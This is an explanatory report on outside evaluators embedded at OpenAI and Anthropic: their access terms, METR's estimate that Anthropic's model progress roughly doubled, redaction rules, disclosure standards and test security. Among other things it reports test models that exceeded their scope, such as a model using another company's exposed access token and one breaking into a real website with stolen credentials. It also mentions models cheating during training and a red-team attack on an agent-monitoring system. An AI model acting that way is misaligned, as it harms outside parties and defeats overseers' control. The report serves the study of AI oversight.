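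The rule about unapproved employees seems harder to defend. An employee who seeks out the evaluators is probably worried about something, and evaluators should hear from that person. Involving OpenAI first would probably reveal that the employee had made contact, and many people would then keep quiet. OpenAI may fear that staff will disclose secrets unrelated to the assessment, but it could limit what evaluators may publish or pass on without knowing who spoke to them. Under the current rule, employees with serious concerns would need another, confidential channel.

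Anthropic's terms are more open, at least on paper. Staff can treat METR's researchers much like colleagues, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them. Even in the 2025 pilot, METR could contact employees privately, although it had interviewed only one by the time it published. Permission to talk does little if few employees use it, so it would help if embedded evaluators reported how many employees they had spoken to and how many had come forward on their own.

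### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's program with Altman's pledge. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She found it absurd to call someone an employee if they had no Slack access and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

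Internal messages would give evaluators a second record to compare with the official one, as the message board did in the Hugging Face investigation. If a safety case stated that staff had investigated every alarm, for example, messages from that week might show whether they had. Slack also contains personal and legal matters unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably exclude some channels, but this is a weak reason to exclude all of them.

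Some of the strongest evidence that OpenAI fell short comes from its own evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's, and in November it called its agreement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo also said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomed the program because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought it plainly did not fulfill Altman's pledge.

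OpenAI has offered several replies, one of which is that this is only a first phase. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learned. Transluce's agreement gives this some support, since it includes an intention to follow up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader, deeper access. But the details are not final, and OpenAI will again decide how far the access goes.

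Raila also said that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and Stanciuc made the same observation about Anthropic's deal with Accenture. This is largely true, though the AI Evaluator Forum has a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under. The lack of standards can't explain why OpenAI's terms were narrower than those Anthropic had given METR a month earlier, since both companies faced it.

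OpenAI's best reply is that it matches access to the task. It says assessors receive some of the same resources that its researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs", and these can include source code, training data and conversations with engineers. Ahmad described this as deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing its safety claims. An evaluator who wants to know whether one training run rewarded cheating may learn more from that run's complete records than from broad access to the company. Limiting access also reduces the damage if somebody steals an evaluator's laptop or password.

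Tailored access works well when everyone knows in advance where the problem might be. It works much worse for finding risks that the company has missed, which OpenAI gave as one of its aims in September. Nobody could have told an investigator in advance to look for a secret message board with 1.2 million entries. Evaluators with narrow access would have to notice a hint of something like that and then persuade the company to let them investigate it.

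A fair test of "employee-like" access is whether an evaluator can see and do roughly what an employee doing the same job could. That doesn't require access to everything, because companies restrict sensitive information among their own staff, and a new researcher would not usually see every training record or contract. Anthropic's terms for METR come reasonably close to meeting this test, because the company modeled them on its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's terms don't, because they require evaluators to get permission to listen to an employee's concerns, which a safety researcher on its staff would not need.

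On December 4, EconoTimes reported that Apollo had accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI was limiting the work to a single part of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale thought this could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result. If Meinke is right, Apollo might be able to report how that part of training shaped the model, but it could hardly judge whether OpenAI's models had attempted subversion during internal use.

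Apollo could at least make this complaint in public, because its agreement lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls meta-transparency. The final reports are also supposed to list questions it couldn't assess. Without the right to disclose these limits, an evaluator might have had to either leave or publish a report that made the assessment look more thorough than it was.

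### Delivered and announced

By early December, only METR's work at Anthropic had produced substantial public findings. On November 5, METR published its assessment of research acceleration at the company and its review of the August risk report's section on automated research. METR calls the assessment high-access. It drew on extensive non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Accenture's evaluation, the more expensive of Anthropic's two main arrangements, was still only an announced partnership.

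The evaluators at OpenAI had mostly just begun. Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December and end in January. Apollo's four months, counted from the announcement, would last until mid-March. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI and METR had only a preliminary agreement on the second of their two assessments.

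All of these programs were voluntary. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and discussed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them on its own. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, each company can decide whether to have them and, as OpenAI's first phase illustrates, what a promise of employee-like access means in practice.

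## METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most direct outside study so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

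### How METR carried out the study

METR wanted to know whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, were growing faster, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use, and training compute (the computing power used to train models).

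METR also received measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. As Brinsa notes, METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it had to accept Anthropic's scores for them.

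### How many benchmarks become one index

METR needed a measure of capability that works over several years, and no single benchmark does. Early models fail nearly every problem on a hard benchmark, and recent models solve nearly every problem on an easy one, so the scores barely distinguish one model from the next. Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index to address this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. When the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, AECI drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The two sets of data overlap too little for anyone to compare AECI scores directly with Epoch AI's.

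The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In a simple form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one point above the difficulty should score 73%, one that is three points above should score 95%, and one that is four points above, 98%. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from enough other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

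METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year after, for example, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, and progress that used to take a year would take a little over six months. For an unreleased model, the day it became available to most Anthropic employees can serve as its launch date, which puts it on the same timeline as public models.

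This ratio depends on how far apart the hard benchmarks are on the scale, but not on the size of a point, because doubling every score would double both slopes. Test results show fairly clearly which benchmarks are harder, but much less clearly how much harder. If the hardest benchmarks are far above the rest, a model that masters them has improved a lot, so recent progress looks fast. The same results imply much less acceleration if those benchmarks are only slightly harder than the others.

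### How much faster Anthropic was improving

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the imprecision of each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

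The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason METR gave is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

Most of the team nevertheless judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this judgment to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a result that a program or another model can grade. They wouldn't have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so the public can examine the index but not the whole case.

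| Finding | Figure | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured, in the main analysis |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Measured |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Judged from the index, redacted data and interviews |
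| Faster growth in training compute as the cause | Ruled out | Judged with confidence from internal data |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Guessed, with substantial uncertainty |

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the simplest reading is that the pace would be about 1.2 without AI. But the effects of AI and other causes overlap. A new researcher, for example, also uses AI, so part of what that person adds depends on both the hire and AI.

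METR had a stronger case for ruling out training compute. Anthropic's use of it kept growing, but no faster than before, so it can't explain why progress sped up. METR thought that much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but that AI had become the main cause by the end of the study.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, the average estimate was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if that estimate were right, it would measure the speedup in individual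 work, not in the company's progress.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. So far it has mainly helped people do the research. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

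### What readers could not see

METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more the company gets out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR gave no figures for how much individual stages of training had sped up or how much of the speedup was due to AI. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

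These omissions affect the most disputed parts of the study. Readers can examine the index and argue about its slope, but they can't see most of METR's reasons for crediting AI. They also can't see the analysis behind its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might therefore have read it differently. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

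Anthropic wanted the details redacted because it thought they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made verification hard and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Anthropic has seen all the evidence, so its agreement is some reason to trust the conclusions, but it doesn't help anyone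 else check them.

### The dropped check and the job offer

Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But outsiders have particular reason to want the answer, because during the study Amodei called for companies to slow capability work so that safety could catch up. The split would be one of the clearest signs of whether Anthropic was doing so.

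METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down its offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. This is a reasonable remedy, though on such a small team the person may have influenced which questions the others asked. Evaluators and AI companies want people with the same skills, so similar conflicts will probably come up.

Money was less of a problem, because METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The need for access creates more lasting pressure, and METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

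Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, though it isn't obvious which result it would have preferred. Investors might like to hear that the company was improving its models twice as fast, but governments might see that as a reason to intervene.

### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

METR's main worry about overstating the acceleration was that it might be limited to tasks that a program or a model can grade. Companies can train models more easily on these tasks, and AI agents can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score. Progress may be much slower on "messy" work, such as deciding which research question is worth a month of effort. METR was uncertain how closely the index tracks this work.

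The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, or if its earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, ordinary progress afterward would look like an acceleration. Factors other than AI could also have contributed more than METR thought, in which case the doubling would still be real but AI would account for less of it.

In the other direction, METR thought full automation might be closer than its central estimate implied. The "signs of life" matter here because once AI can do an important part of training on its own, people no longer slow that part down.

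Anthropic's benchmarks also have few problems left that are hard for its models. In the example above, a model's score rises by 23 percentage points when its capability goes from zero to one point above the benchmark's difficulty, but by only about 3 when it goes from three to four points above. Near the top of the scale, a few badly written questions or lucky answers can therefore change a model's estimated capability a lot. This makes recent progress harder to measure and could make the estimate too high or too low.

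### How fast the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra of METR took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

A model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to supply all the extra growth. If compute and methods had each supplied half of the earlier growth, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

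Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

rate of improvement in methods = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human staff is growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra therefore estimates the required increase at about ten times.

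This is a stronger claim than saying that each researcher has nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The estimate is close to the 12 times from the Slack polls, but this is only weak support because METR didn't put much weight on the polls and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The calculation also assumes the doubling, and if the true acceleration was 1.4 times, far less help from AI would explain it.

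### Another explanation for the speed-up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) made the most serious challenge to METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments that began in 2024 and later discussed the METR study. The blogger's alternative cause is reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI adopted it on a large scale in 2024. In the blogger's view, Anthropic got the same benefit about a year later, and people mistook it for the effect of AI assistance.

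Public data give this some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models.

When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, so the leading edge of the industry didn't speed up twice and end up four times as fast.

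Industry totals can mislead in a similar way when a fast-growing company comes to make up more of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of revenue.

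As far as readers can see, METR's findings don't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. A better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in training compute, so ruling out compute doesn't rule out reasoning training. The fact that the faster pace has lasted doesn't rule it out either, because OpenAI's lasted too. METR also agrees that other factors were important in late 2025, so its account is right only if AI became the main cause during 2026 while the pace stayed high. This is quite possible, since the gains from a new method can fade just as agents become more useful, but it is more complicated than a single cause for the faster pace.

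METR may well have had the evidence to settle this, because it saw internal metrics on reinforcement learning and compute figures for each area of training. But its reasons for crediting AI are mostly redacted, so nostalgebraist's objection is still a good reason to treat the 80% as a guess. The objection is much weaker against the finding that Anthropic sped up, which nostalgebraist accepts.

### Surprise, and the lack of it

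Many informed readers had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised more by these readers' reaction than by the result, because Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. The extrapolation suggested that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

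Cotra called the study the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If each improvement in the models keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. One year of faster progress can't establish that the acceleration will compound in this way.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted the redactions and the wide range of estimates but still thought the central finding was significant. Lorica thought it made the open question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement more pressing for regulators. METR's study shows why this is hard to define. Anthropic could have doubled its pace while people still directed all the most important work, and nobody could agree on how much of the increase to credit to AI.

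### What access revealed that public data had not

Outsiders already had signs of a change from Anthropic's published figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to that figure, assuming that each line of code was as useful as before. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. Even a doubling of output would not imply much faster progress overall. In Cotra's formula, doubling labor makes methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. If methods account for half of all progress, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

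The change was also visible in public benchmark scores, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it would last. Claude Mythos Preview had scored so well that its gains might have been a one-time jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of that model, considered whether Anthropic had trained a much larger model than usual. If so, progress might slow again as the company's use of compute returned to its trend. The analysis had to guess the model's training compute from Anthropic's overall supply. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on the company's index.

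METR could look at the training compute directly and rule out faster compute growth as the cause. It could also see the scores of newer, unreleased models. These stayed on the faster trend, which made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, they also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who followed only public releases would have had to wait for Anthropic to launch those models.

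## Confidentiality, redaction and security

METR studied Anthropic's acceleration using internal figures that would also interest any competitor. Whenever outsiders study research automation, they need information that the company has reason to keep from competitors. Companies and evaluators manage this conflict with contract terms that set what evaluators may take away and publish. Most of these terms give the company some control over what the public learns, so it matters whom the secrecy protects.

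### Whom the secrecy protects

Some secrecy protects the public. In an exercise that METR described in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found new vulnerabilities. Publishing details of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. It might also help the agents evade monitoring, because they can search the web and their successors may train on published text. Customers' chats and employees' personal data also deserve protection, whatever the company wants.

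Competitors could use launch dates, prices and product plans, but the public would lose little if they did. A company can still reasonably keep this information private, and evaluators seldom need to publish it.

Training methods are harder to classify. A company that has found a cheaper way to train models wants to keep the method secret to protect its lead. But a leak could also help other developers go faster, including careless ones, so people who worry about the pace of AI have a reason to want secrecy too. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's study. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the company's commercial interests.

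Readers can't judge a blacked-out passage, so they depend on the reason the company gives. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and labeled each with a reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked the labels against the full text. Anthropic had labeled four passages as intellectual property, but one of them was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security.

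METR considered the general scope of the five redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

A company can withhold a fact without redacting anything, by leaving it out of its report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each of the things it told METR privately, but METR did publish some of them. For example, Anthropic's scan for training environments that reward power-seeking failed to run on 4% of the environments. A basic human check of that 4% found nothing that looked more worrying than the rest.

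### Why research automation is the hard case

An evaluator can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice by quoting its answers, which reveal little to competitors about how the company built it. Once the chatbot is on sale, other people can repeat the test.

Evidence of research acceleration reveals how the company works. A chart showing that a new method had halved the cost of pretraining would be excellent evidence, but rivals who saw it would learn that such a gain is possible and where to look for it. That knowledge is valuable even without the details of the method.

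Rivals can also work out a secret by combining figures that look harmless separately. If an evaluator reported that a company's effective compute had grown 12-fold and its methods had become four times as efficient, anyone could divide 12 by 4 and find that its training compute had tripled. A careful company would therefore remove more than the one number it wanted to hide, and readers couldn't easily tell whether the extra redactions protected that number or concealed something else.

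Ordinary product secrets often lose value at launch, when customers and competitors can examine the product. A company may never launch a model it uses for research, so it has no obvious date after which it could safely publish the details.

### What evaluators may publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its earlier contracts with evaluators. The excerpts required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information included every output of an unreleased model and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator would have needed permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. One excerpt ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

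METR, Сизов, Mowshowitz and Transluce describe the terms of four later agreements.

| Agreement | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | METR disclosed this condition |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Only narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; no veto | Whether it considers the redactions justified, without revealing what they cover |
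| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

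It makes sense for lawyers to check a report for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff should approve it, since their job includes protecting the company's image. In this case, METR's approved report still described the model's frequent cheating.

How easily a company can abuse a redaction right depends mostly on how broad the categories of information it covers are. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. The letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. Anthropic's categories are fairly similar. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is much looser because it covers "non-public information",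 which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. But even the letter's rule might have allowed many of the cuts to METR's study, since a company can call most details of its training intellectual property.

OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to redact findings "simply because" they are unfavorable is useful, but OpenAI could break it without much risk. An embarrassing fact about an internal system is usually also confidential, so the company would nearly always have a second reason for removing it. Evaluators could expose a pattern by publishing how many favorable and unfavorable findings the company removed. If it cut 3 of 20 favorable findings and 12 of 20 unfavorable ones, readers would have good reason to be suspicious without learning any secrets. The evaluator would have to classify the findings before the company saw the draft.

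Rewording is harder to notice than redaction because it leaves no visible gap. The clearest case is Anthropic's August risk report, where Brinsa compared the public wording on acceleration with the private version.

The main defense against all of this is the right to disclose limits. After METR published its report on GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Sato listed what it had redacted: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. A list like that places almost no burden on the company and lets readers judge roughly how much they are missing.

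Evaluators can abuse this right too. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation might say that the redactions made no difference when they did. One with a weak argument might imply that the best evidence was in the redacted part. Someone else has to read the full version to catch either abuse. METR does this for Anthropic's risk reports, but its own redacted study needs a second reader. The UK parliamentary committee that asked about the redactions could have been that reader if Anthropic had agreed to share the unredacted text.

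### Findings the public may never see

Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Managers therefore can't hide a result from the committee by redacting it, and committee members can question managers about details that would be risky to publish. The committee could still do nothing, and OpenAI could cite the committee's involvement as proof of oversight. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing inaction if the committee had to state publicly when it received the findings, whether the public version represents them fairly and what it asked the company to do. Transluce's published terms don't require any of this.

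The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction for the study of research automation. OpenAI decides which models to release, so if Transluce found a serious problem in a research model, OpenAI could block publication by not releasing the model.

OpenAI's 2025 contracts were slightly more flexible on this point. They defined a non-public model as one that the company hadn't released by the proposed publication date, so an evaluator could wait for the release before publishing. Waiting wouldn't have helped with the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to release.

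Companies can protect secrets without completely banning evaluators from discussing internal models, since METR published general conclusions about four companies' internal models in its Frontier Risk Report. Even under a ban, evaluators should at least be able to say how many internal-only models they examined and whether their public conclusions also hold for those models. If a company refuses even that, readers should assume that the public report contains very little information about its research models.

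Delays before publication have a better justification. According to Constantin, OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software makers the same time, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But if a finding doesn't need a fix, such as evidence that research has sped up, a delay only keeps the public uninformed for longer.

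A company could also use a delay to let a finding go out of date. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose so fast in 2026 that two years of secrecy, as in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, would make most findings about automation useless. This abuse would be easy to spot if each report gave the dates when the company received each finding and fixed the problem. A deadline that the company couldn't extend on its own would also help.

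### What AEF-1 covers

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has tried to standardize these disclosures in AEF-1, its minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators fill in a checklist about how they worked, including whether the company had organizational or financial control over them and whether they disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Readers can compare these specific answers, which are more useful than a general claim to be independent. METR has used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report.

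An evaluator's disclosures can be accurate and still omit important ties to the company being evaluated. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the checklist question of whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the provider last month, recently consulted for it or has a job offer from it. METR answered no for its study of Anthropic, although a team member had discussed a job there. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI, and the checklist didn't mention that person's previous employment.

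A conscientious evaluator would probably report most of these ties anyway, because AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. METR did disclose the job talks elsewhere in its study. But a checklist is most useful for less conscientious evaluators, and the gap would be easy to close. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators cover both conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

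AEF-1 is also weak on evaluators' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that even financial control by a competitor wouldn't violate the clause on control, which mentions only the company under evaluation. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman found these cases by comparing reports with personal websites and company announcements, and anyone can check an evaluator's answers the same way.

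A checklist can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access. An evaluator may soften a report without being asked, leaving no contract clause or email to expose it. The September letter calls for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR is in a fairly strong financial position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but donors can't replace access to a company's records. A guaranteed term of several years would help more, because the company couldn't end the work after the first critical report.

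### Evaluators as a security risk

Companies also have reason to worry that evaluators might lose confidential information. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR held non-public information from four competitors at once, which made it an attractive target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. The key was for public models, and the theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been far more serious. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

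Each additional evaluator can catch problems that others miss, but also adds some risk of a leak. If each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 8% with four evaluators and 18% with ten.

Working on company machines, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces the risk of leaks because the data stay inside the company. But the company could watch what evaluators search for and prepare its explanations, or remove records before anyone asked for them. Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing in advance with the company on what it may monitor, and by keeping their own list of requests elsewhere, without confidential details. The company needs logs that would show if an evaluator copied files for another purpose. An independent custodian could hold both sets of records so that neither side could alter them later.

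Testing a dangerous model can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. OpenAI (2026) described two such incidents in August. In one, AISI asked agents to break into simulated networks. It turned off the models' safeguards against hacking and gave them internet access to download tools, but didn't tell them exactly how they were allowed to use that access. AISI found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. There was no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it about an hour later.

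In the other case, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, misconfigured a test. It told the models they had no internet access, but they did. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, so a model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how the company decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, how evaluators isolate and monitor their tests, when they must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident. Stricter rules seem justified here. But evaluators often need weaker safeguards to find out what a model can do, and a company could refuse these requests on security grounds when its real concern was a bad result.

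One way to detect this is to compare the rules for outsiders with those for the company's own staff. If staff can run an experiment with weaker safeguards and evaluators can't run the same one under the same supervision, the company should have to explain why. Models have also attacked outside systems during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, so it isn't clear that the companies test more safely than outsiders do.

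### Disclosure and competition

Some people argue that openness about internal models would ease the competition between AI companies, and others fear that it would help rivals catch up. The effect depends on whether companies share measurements of their progress, access to the models or the methods behind them.

Publishing measurements reveals the least. A company that can't see its rivals' progress may assume the worst and rush, and accurate figures could either correct that assumption or confirm it. METR's findings about Anthropic, for example, are unlikely to reassure OpenAI. Since measurements are as likely to alarm competitors as to calm them, the better reason to publish them is that governments and the public need them. NPR reports that METR's study has already led to calls for new regulation, even though readers saw little of the evidence.

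Companies can release some of this information voluntarily. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's recent publication of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows that pretraining is improving, but not how. Rivals might still learn something from a sudden drop, which is a reason to publish the figures a few months late or as a range.

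A bolder proposal would require companies to let rivals' researchers use any model their own staff use. Suppose an internal model doubles the pace of research at the company that built it. After a year, that company has made two years of progress and an equally good rival has made one. If both could use the model, both would have made two years of progress. The first company would then have less reason to build an even better research model, since its rival would benefit just as much. Outsiders could also find dangerous behavior the developer had missed.

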